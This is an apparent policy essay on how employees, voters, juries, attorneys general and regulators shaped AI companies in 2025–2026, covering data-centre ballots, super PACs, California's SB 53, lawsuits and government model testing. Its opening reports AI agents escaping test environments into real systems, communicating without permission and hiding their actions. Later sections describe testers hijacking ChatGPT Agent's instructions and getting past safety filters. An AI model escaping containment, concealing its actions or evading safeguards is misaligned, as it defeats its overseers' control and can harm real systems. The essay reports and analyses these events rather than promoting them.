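OpenAI slowed some of its work in August 2026, but safety incidents may explain the slowdown better than employees' objections do. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped test environments and got into real computer systems. According to NPR, OpenAI's agents had also communicated with one another without permission and tried to hide what they had done. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

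On 18 August, OpenAI said it was pausing some model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company had found that its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. TechSpot (2026) reports an estimate that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, would take about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI presented the slowdown as a response to the recent incidents but did not say when it had started or would end.

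This was a much bigger concession than the ones employees had won. It came three weeks after "Pacing the Frontier", but the breach had also alarmed employees and may have helped persuade many of them to sign. If the breach moved both the employees and the executives, the order in which they acted is weak evidence of whether one group influenced the other.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't show why OpenAI paused. Both companies had incidents, and employees of both signed the statement. Yet days before OpenAI's pause, Anthropic was insisting that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. So neither an incident nor the statement was enough by itself to make a company pause. OpenAI may have paused because of its test results for Astra, or because its executives judged the risk differently than Anthropic's did.

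The breach happened in July, a month after Brockman's message about the super PAC and long after the disputes over Maven and Altman, so it can't explain those events. But it is a strong rival explanation for OpenAI's later decisions, including the California endorsements and the promise to outside evaluators.

Employees also matter after an incident because they help work out what happened. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and METR's review with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, showed the scale of the attack. Executives may take such findings more seriously than an open letter. If so, employees influence the company by doing their jobs well, mostly out of public view.

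### What the public adds

Employees' expertise can influence a company's decisions without public understanding, as it did when OpenAI's staff brought back Altman. The argument over the super PAC Leading the Future also took place mostly in private. But Brockman was worried about how the group reflected on OpenAI, which would have mattered less if nobody outside had known or cared who was funding it. People needed to know who had given the money and what the group wanted, but they didn't need to know how a language model works.

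Coxon's resignation shows how a better-informed public might help more. Over 100 million people heard that AI could kill them, but most had no way to tell whether this was a forecast or a disclosure, and no specific decision to ask Anthropic about. A public that knew what outside evaluators do could ask whether Anthropic and OpenAI were giving them access. That would give some support to an employee who raised the same question inside the company.

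The public can also make it safer for employees to speak up, through the lawmakers it elects. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers responsible for dealing with it. The law doesn't list nonprofits such as METR as recipients, so employees who take concerns to them can't count on the same protection.

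## Voters, ballots and campaign money

Voters can elect lawmakers who protect whistleblowers, and they can influence the AI industry more directly through ballot measures. On 3 November 2026, people in ten US states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the industry in 40. In the other, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

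According to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Not all were bans. Some of the Illinois questions were only advisory, and a Wisconsin community will now vote on any development costing more than $450 million.

Citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, and overall 77% of voters rejected data centres (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Opposition was about as common among voters in general. In an NBC exit poll, 76% said they would oppose a data centre being built where they live (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). This suggests that the towns that organised votes were not unusually hostile.

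### What voters objected to

Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people on the doorstep almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Others worried about water, air pollution, noise and losing land. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an El Paso organiser said some rural voters in Texas resented hearing that there was no money for schools while data centres got tax breaks.

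These complaints aren't about how AI models behave. Voters needed to know some things, such as who pays for new power lines, but they could vote for a ban without knowing whether the data center would train a frontier model or store photos. The results are therefore poor evidence that voters understand AI, though they are good evidence that people will act against a local burden.

### Cancelled projects and moved ones

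Eight Ohio cities and villages voted to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, and at least one developer dropped its plan as a result. Vantage Data Centers said its proposal in Oregon, one of the eight, would "not move forward as proposed" (AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026)).

The bans may have less effect elsewhere. Meta plans a data centre of up to 1,400 megawatts in Piqua, 56 times the new limit. The city had already signed agreements for it, and AIStockWire says it is unclear whether the ban applies. Piqua's voters also recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project. In Trenton, the ban doesn't cover Amazon's 18-building site because it is outside the city limits. Nobody had proposed a data centre in Granville, where 82% voted for a ban.

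Developers can also go where residents have less say. In May 2026 the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6–1 against advancing a data centre on city land. In June the federal government approved one on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, describes this case and a West Virginia law that exempts certain data centres from local rules. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said investment would go to communities "that have not shut themselves off".

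Opposition has also changed the terms companies offer. OpenAI now says that data centre developers should pay for grid upgrades and should not sign secret deals with local officials. It cancelled a confidentiality agreement with a Georgia county in July, according to Kump. That was four months before the election, so local protests are a likelier cause than the ballots. OpenAI is also backing a new group that will write standards for data centres and try to prevent moratoriums (Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*).

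### Texas and the threat of a statewide pause

A governor can affect far more projects than a town can. Gina Hinojosa won in Texas after promising to pause new data centre approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. Cleanview, a market research firm, estimates that the pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned projects, according to Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026). A quarter of the AI infrastructure planned for the United States is in Texas (Bickerton, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, 2026). Georgia and Maine also elected governors who want a pause.

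The pause could be short, because Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and the legislative session ends around the middle of the year. But the Texas legislature normally meets only every other year, so developers could wait much longer if it fails to agree. Developers may also find ways to continue. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, notes that no single state office decides whether a project proceeds. The Data Center Coalition says its members will keep building.

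The issue of data centres may not have won Hinojosa the election. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But people can name several major factors, and few chose AI when other pollsters asked for a single top issue. Heatmap News concludes that data centres probably changed few votes. Ellis County, which leads Texas in requests for data centre permits, voted for Hinojosa's opponent, Governor Greg Abbott.

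Still, Abbott had acted as if the issue could lose him votes. In September, a year after calling Texas the epicentre of AI development, he told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. In July, the developer Diode Ventures had already cancelled a project in East Texas and blamed Abbott's tougher stance on rural sites (Huff (2026), in *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash*). Local anger therefore seems to have changed the governor's position, which in turn changed a company's plans, before anyone voted.

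If several states do pause construction, frontier developers will be affected. One Texas site, Nexus Hubbard, is planned at 6,400 megawatts, mostly for Anthropic. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

### What the super PACs bought

AI companies' executives and investors spent heavily on the same elections. Leading the Future, the super PAC network from which OpenAI's president withheld a second donation, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, though Anthropic barred its own gifts from being used on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

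The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. They spent 42% of it, $21.3 million, on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York assemblyman with a computer science degree, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. He lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

Bores lost after Leading the Future attacked him, so it could look as if the group's money had defeated a candidate who understood AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that the industry will target them if they push for regulation without its involvement. A few politicians could get that message even if the advertisements changed no votes.

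But AI groups spent more supporting Bores than opposing him. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) counts $19 million for him from groups that favour AI safety rules and $8 million against him from Leading the Future. The total is higher than Sledge's, probably because it includes groups outside the two networks. In addition, Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

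Leading the Future gained little from the result. According to Encode, an advocacy group, Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores and also supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not support.

Bores thinks the money helped the cause because it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also credited industry groups with making AI more visible to voters. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI's importance rose more than any other issue's, but AI still ranked 29th of 39 issues.

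The advertisements can't have taught voters much about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". If this spending made AI a more prominent issue, that was probably because reporters and opponents talked about who was paying.

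By the autumn, money from the AI industry had become a political liability. More than 100 Democratic campaign staff asked party leaders to refuse donations from the AI super PAC Leading the Future. In a poll of likely voters in three Midwestern states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped the campaign, though a rival super PAC commissioned the poll.

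By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest sum, $4.8 million from Leading the Future's affiliates, supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network backed them, so the Democrats' strong performance overall explains these results at least as well as anger at AI money does. Many candidates backed by the networks won safe seats, but White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that they were always going to win. Those winners may still be grateful for the support. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

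### How California's law got weaker

An election victory doesn't by itself create any new duty for a company. California's experience shows how much a popular proposal can be weakened before it becomes law.

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable AI models. Polls by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 59–70% of Californians supported it. When a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce described the bill as creating a new state agency and exposing small startups to large fines, 28% of respondents supported it and 46% opposed it. Few respondents can have known the bill well if a description could change their answers that much.

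OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic gave an amended version cautious support. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed in September 2025.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
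| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
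| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of computing used in training, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have owed $100 million for a first violation that caused serious harm. Under SB 53, it would owe at most $1 million, a small sum for a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act was similarly weakened before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after the sponsors agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect in January 2027.

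### What developers now have to do

Most of the largest developers had promised to publish safety plans before SB 53 required them to. Sixteen AI companies made that promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The law mainly added a power for California's attorney general to fine a company for breaking its own plan.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's published plan required. OpenAI replied that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to that model. Without the law, the group could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise. But companies can also respond to the law by writing vaguer plans.

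SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally. The office keeps these summaries confidential, so a few officials learn more from the law than the public does.

None of this obliges a developer to delay a model. In September 2026 even the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws could only ask frontier developers to agree among themselves on a pace of development that outsiders could verify. They wrote that legislation would probably be too slow (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

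### Attempts to override state laws

Congress could cancel state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republican leaders considered adding a similar measure to that year's defence bill but did not.

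President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The president can't repeal a state law by order, so in March 2026 the White House also sent Congress recommendations for a national law.

In November 2026, Leading the Future still wanted a federal law overriding state AI laws. It will now need help from Democrats, who won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Democrats could agree to override state laws in return for strict federal rules, and the details of that deal would matter more to frontier developers than anything in SB 53.

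### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Some Democrats want to go much further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities or shows certain warning signs. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the magazine Reason, argues that the bill would reach systems already in use.

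The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. It expires with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It would then normally need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and two-thirds of each chamber if Trump vetoed it. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Anthropic would have far more to lose from that ban than from a safety report, because its core plan is to use AI to build better AI.

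### When policy follows opinion

Polls show large majorities for stricter AI rules, but American governments often don't act on what most people want. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion on 1,779 proposed national policies between 1981 and 2002 with what the government did. When about 80% of people wanted a change, they got it 43% of the time. Gilens and Page found that the average citizen's opinion had almost no independent effect after accounting for the views of wealthy people and organised interest groups.

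Critics think this exaggerates the power of the rich. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien studied the same proposals and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. Omar Bashir argued that the statistical method would miss ordinary people's influence even if it were substantial. But the critics don't dispute that popular changes often fail, partly because American lawmaking gives opponents many chances to block them.

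Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips studied 39 state policies and found that they matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often when the public was paying attention. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics and the Texas case, where Abbott changed course once data centres became an election issue. SB 1047 got less attention from voters, and its industry opponents had more influence over the outcome.

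None of these researchers measured whether people understood the policies they supported, so they can't rule out that understanding had an effect. In the AI cases, detailed knowledge mattered most among the few people who wrote the legislation. Voters who disliked their electricity bills could organise a local vote that no governor could veto, so they put more pressure on developers than voters who could have explained SB 53.

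Campaigns are harder to organise across larger areas. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Yet the campaign group Conserve Ohio failed to get a permanent statewide limit onto the 2026 ballot, because it had collected only about 70,000 signatures. It says it now has 130,000 of the roughly 410,000 it needs for the November 2027 ballot.

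## Juries, attorneys general and technical regulators

A single family can sue an AI company if it has a lawyer, some evidence and a legal claim that a judge will allow. Most such cases end before a verdict, but the company still has to consider what a jury might decide.

### The price of avoiding a verdict

Suppose a developer thinks it has a 20% chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit, so its expected loss is $100 million. A trial would also cost it $20 million in legal fees and managers' time, and perhaps $30 million in bad publicity as its internal documents came out. It should then accept any settlement below $150 million. If the evidence is damaging and the company expects jurors to understand it, its estimated chance of losing rises, and so does the amount it should be willing to pay to settle. If the case depends on a misunderstanding of how AI works, better-informed jurors would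 lower that amount.

Anthropic settled a copyright case on this kind of reasoning. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued it in 2024 over books it had used to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. He then let the three writers sue on behalf of other copyright holders and scheduled a trial for December.

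American juries can award between $750 and $150,000 per work for deliberate copyright infringement. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case covering about 482,000 books, or about $3,000 a book. A jury could have awarded between $360 million and $72 billion for that many books. Even if Anthropic had been 98% sure that a jury would award the minimum, a 2% chance of the maximum would have made its expected loss about $1.8 billion.

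A second judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, rejecting arguments that the sum was too small (Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026)). By then authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)).

Jurors would not have needed to know how a language model learns, because Alsup had already decided that question in Anthropic's favour. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to withdraw or retrain Claude. It cost the equivalent of 4.5% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic had already started buying and scanning printed books, which Alsup allowed.

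### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, made a larger change to its product after lawsuits against it. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Google had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that the US Constitution protected a chatbot's words as speech. Companies had hoped the free-speech defence would end such cases early. Without it, they might have to show a jury their internal documents.

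In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states on undisclosed terms. Because the ban came first, it was not a condition of the settlement. The lawsuits probably contributed to the ban, but the Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and California had passed a law on them earlier in October.

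### What jurors decided about Instagram and YouTube

Meta and Google faced a jury in 2026 over social media. A 20-year-old Californian known as Kaley, or K.G.M., said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had worsened her depression and body dysmorphia. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters, because Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects companies from liability for what their users post.

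The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) shows the seven questions that jurors answered about Instagram:

1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating it?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Should Meta have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors?
4. Should it have known that users would not realise this?
5. Did it fail to warn them adequately?
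6. Would a reasonable company have warned them?
7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in the harm?

None of the questions is about how a recommendation algorithm works. The hardest was probably causation. Meta and Google pointed to abuse at home that appeared in Kaley's medical records, and said her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Jurors only had to find that the companies had contributed substantially to her problems, not that they had caused all of them.

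The jury answered yes to every question and awarded $6 million, with Meta to pay 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Jurors took more than 40 hours over nine days to decide, according to Fortune (2026). Good Morning America reported that they split ten to two on every question. A civil verdict in California needs nine of twelve votes, so two more dissenting jurors could have prevented the verdict.

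Jurors who spoke to AFP mostly talked about the people involved and the precautions taken. One, Victoria, said Mark Zuckerberg changed parts of his testimony "back and forth". She said the jury looked closely at what the platforms did to prevent harm, and wanted the companies to feel the award. Mock-jury research suggests that checklists and notebooks help jurors with technical evidence, but this jury seems to have relied more on judging whether executives were honest.

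Victoria also said she had learned a lot. A trial can teach twelve jurors far more about a company's decisions than a public campaign could, because they spend weeks hearing engineers and executives answer questions. So jurors may need less prior knowledge than voters or customers.

In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). By mid-July, both Meta and Google had appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A higher court could still reject the argument about design that kept Section 230 from blocking the case.

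An award of $6 million is trivial for Meta and Google, but this was a test case for about 2,000 others. If Meta had to pay the same $4.2 million share in each of them, it would owe about $8.4 billion. In October Meta settled the second Los Angeles case during jury selection, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

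### The settlement that interrupted a trial

State attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, can seek much larger penalties than one injured person can. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety. In August, a court there also ordered the company to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people.

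That month California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, saying it had misled the public about the risks of Instagram and Facebook to teenagers. On 25 August the states' lawyers showed an Instagram design director a slide from a 2023 presentation he had co-written. It read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Meta and the states gave the judge a settlement at six the next morning (Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026)).

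The slide can't have produced the whole deal overnight, since lawyers need longer than that to agree on terms for about 50 states and territories. The possible award probably mattered more. Fortune (2026) reported that the states had argued penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta chose to settle before hearing the jury's findings, even though the jury was only advisory (Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*) and the judge would not have had to follow them.

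Meta denied wrongdoing but accepted these terms, among others:

- It will pay $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its rivals accept similar rules.
- Under-18s get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either limit.
- Meta must check users' ages and stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has.
- An independent auditor can inspect its data and internal documents.

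The guaranteed payments come to $1.2 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The limits on use may matter more, because Meta earns money from the time people spend on its apps. A court judgment makes these limits binding, so Meta cannot drop them at will as it could a company policy (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)).

Competition also shaped the terms. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent duties, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block starts at 10 p.m. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta loses less by restricting teenagers if they can't move to another app.

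The settlement also stopped evidence from reaching the public. In Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Parents who learned from the trial how Meta thought about fines may never find out whether the new limits work.

### The cases against OpenAI

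In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had recognised how serious his conversations were but had not ended them. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also said OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. Jurors could follow that comparison without knowing how the technology works.

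OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). As in Kaley's case, a jury would have to separate the product's effect from the effects of other troubles in the user's life.

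Other questions will need more technical knowledge. If a family argues that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to agree with people too readily, jurors may have to decide whether a safer version was possible and whether it would have answered differently. The Raines' lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous version to win the AI race. That would put a release decision, and whatever documents explain it, before a jury.

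The cases are moving slowly. In early 2026 a California court grouped Raine's case with about a dozen others, but a judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). These rulings let the families continue, but do not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

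On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it wanted to improve in ChatGPT, and a month later it introduced parental controls. The suit and the news coverage came at the same time, so it is hard to tell which did more to speed up these changes.

On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, following Florida, which sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They also object to its collection of children's data. A deception claim can be easier to prove than one about a death, because it depends on what the company told people and what it knew.

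After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Iowa went further and brought a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. Of these claims, this one deals most closely with internal work that customers never see. The judge has not yet decided whether Iowa's law covers the claim.

### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had already influenced who controls OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its commercial arm later grew into one of the world's most valuable companies. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed converting that arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit would have received shares in the new corporation but lost control of it.

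OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states protect charitable assets. Either could have gone to court to block OpenAI's plan to restructure. Even a delay past the end of 2025 would have let investors led by SoftBank cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion.

Civil society groups gave the two offices arguments and a reason to act. Public Citizen asked California to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status in January 2024. A coalition of more than 60 nonprofits later urged the state to protect the charity's assets. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton published a detailed legal case against the plan. Elon Musk was also suing to stop it.

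OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had decided to keep its nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. This is unusually direct evidence of outside pressure on a frontier developer. But the pressure came through a few dozen people who understood charity law, and it worked because the attorneys general could have stopped the restructuring.

Both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company and these powers:

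- It appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- When directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Its chair can't be a director of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before making major changes to how it is governed.

The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments to them. But although the committee can stop a release, it doesn't have to in any particular case. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at first, although OpenAI agreed to appoint, within a year, at least two who didn't. Critics doubted that directors who sat on both boards would supervise themselves strictly.

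This power mostly does not apply to other developers. Anthropic, Google and Meta were never charities, so an attorney general who wanted similar control over their safety decisions would need a different law.

### What technical regulators can test and demand

Judges and attorneys general usually act after something has gone wrong or a company has asked for permission. Technical regulators could in principle find a problem before release. Of the three best-known bodies, only the EU's has legal power over developers.

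| Body | What it can test | What it can demand | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing | None |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models on the EU market | Documents, access to a model, safety measures, or its withdrawal | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

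The British and American bodies began in 2023 as "AI safety institutes", and both changed their names in 2025. Neither was set up with the power to block a release. Other parts of the US government can do more damage to a company, as the Pentagon showed when it threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which formally holds its powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue could owe as much as $1.2 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The power to fine is only a few months old, so there is little record to judge it by.

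The Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks themselves, and the Office checks that they do. Developers don't need the Office's approval before releasing a model. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to a dangerous model, which is a legal version of the "fire alarms" that theorists of political oversight describe.

### When government testers found a fault

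In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites on a person's behalf, and found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

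OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased prototypes and versions of the model with some protections removed, and the institute tried to get past the safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and the company changed its filters and some of its policies in response. Anthropic gave both governments similar access, and it redesigned part of its system after one method of evading the safeguards proved serious enough to require it.

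These are good examples of outside experts changing a product. The testers needed skills that few people have, and no public campaign was involved. But these accounts come from the companies themselves, and the companies wanted the faults fixed. Neither company said the findings had made it delay a release.

Voluntary testing works less well when a company doesn't want to wait. In 2024 American testers got past the built-in safeguards of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most attempts, and Anthropic released it anyway. In 2025 Google gave the UK institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its safety promises, but they had no law to enforce.

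The institute may also hesitate to publish a damaging report, because the developer can respond by refusing access to its next model. The EU AI Office has less of this problem because it can demand access and fine a company that refuses.

### Does a better-informed public produce better-informed officials?

The UK institute has cost about £66 million a year, or roughly £1 per person in Britain. Spending the same amount on lessons for the public would not teach many people to find a flaw in ChatGPT Agent. When only specialists can detect a problem, paying a few of them is better value, provided they get access and someone acts on what they find.

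Public understanding could still help by persuading politicians to fund such people. The history of the two institutes only weakly supports this idea. Britain put £100 million into its original AI taskforce in 2023, while Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute's first year. The public is wary of AI in both countries, so public opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had made AI safety a personal priority.

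Recruitment depends even less on general AI literacy. The UK institute hired senior researchers who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it paid well by civil service standards. A ten-minute daily course by text message would not produce more researchers like these, though university courses might. Governments must also compete with companies that can pay far more.

Voters probably matter most when they give attorneys general and regulators political backing, which doesn't require much technical knowledge. California's and Delaware's attorneys general are elected, so they have a reason to care whether voters would notice a weak deal with OpenAI. The European Commission may need public support if it fines an American developer. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies, and the Commission would find it easier to risk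 tariffs if European voters thought the rules were worth the cost.
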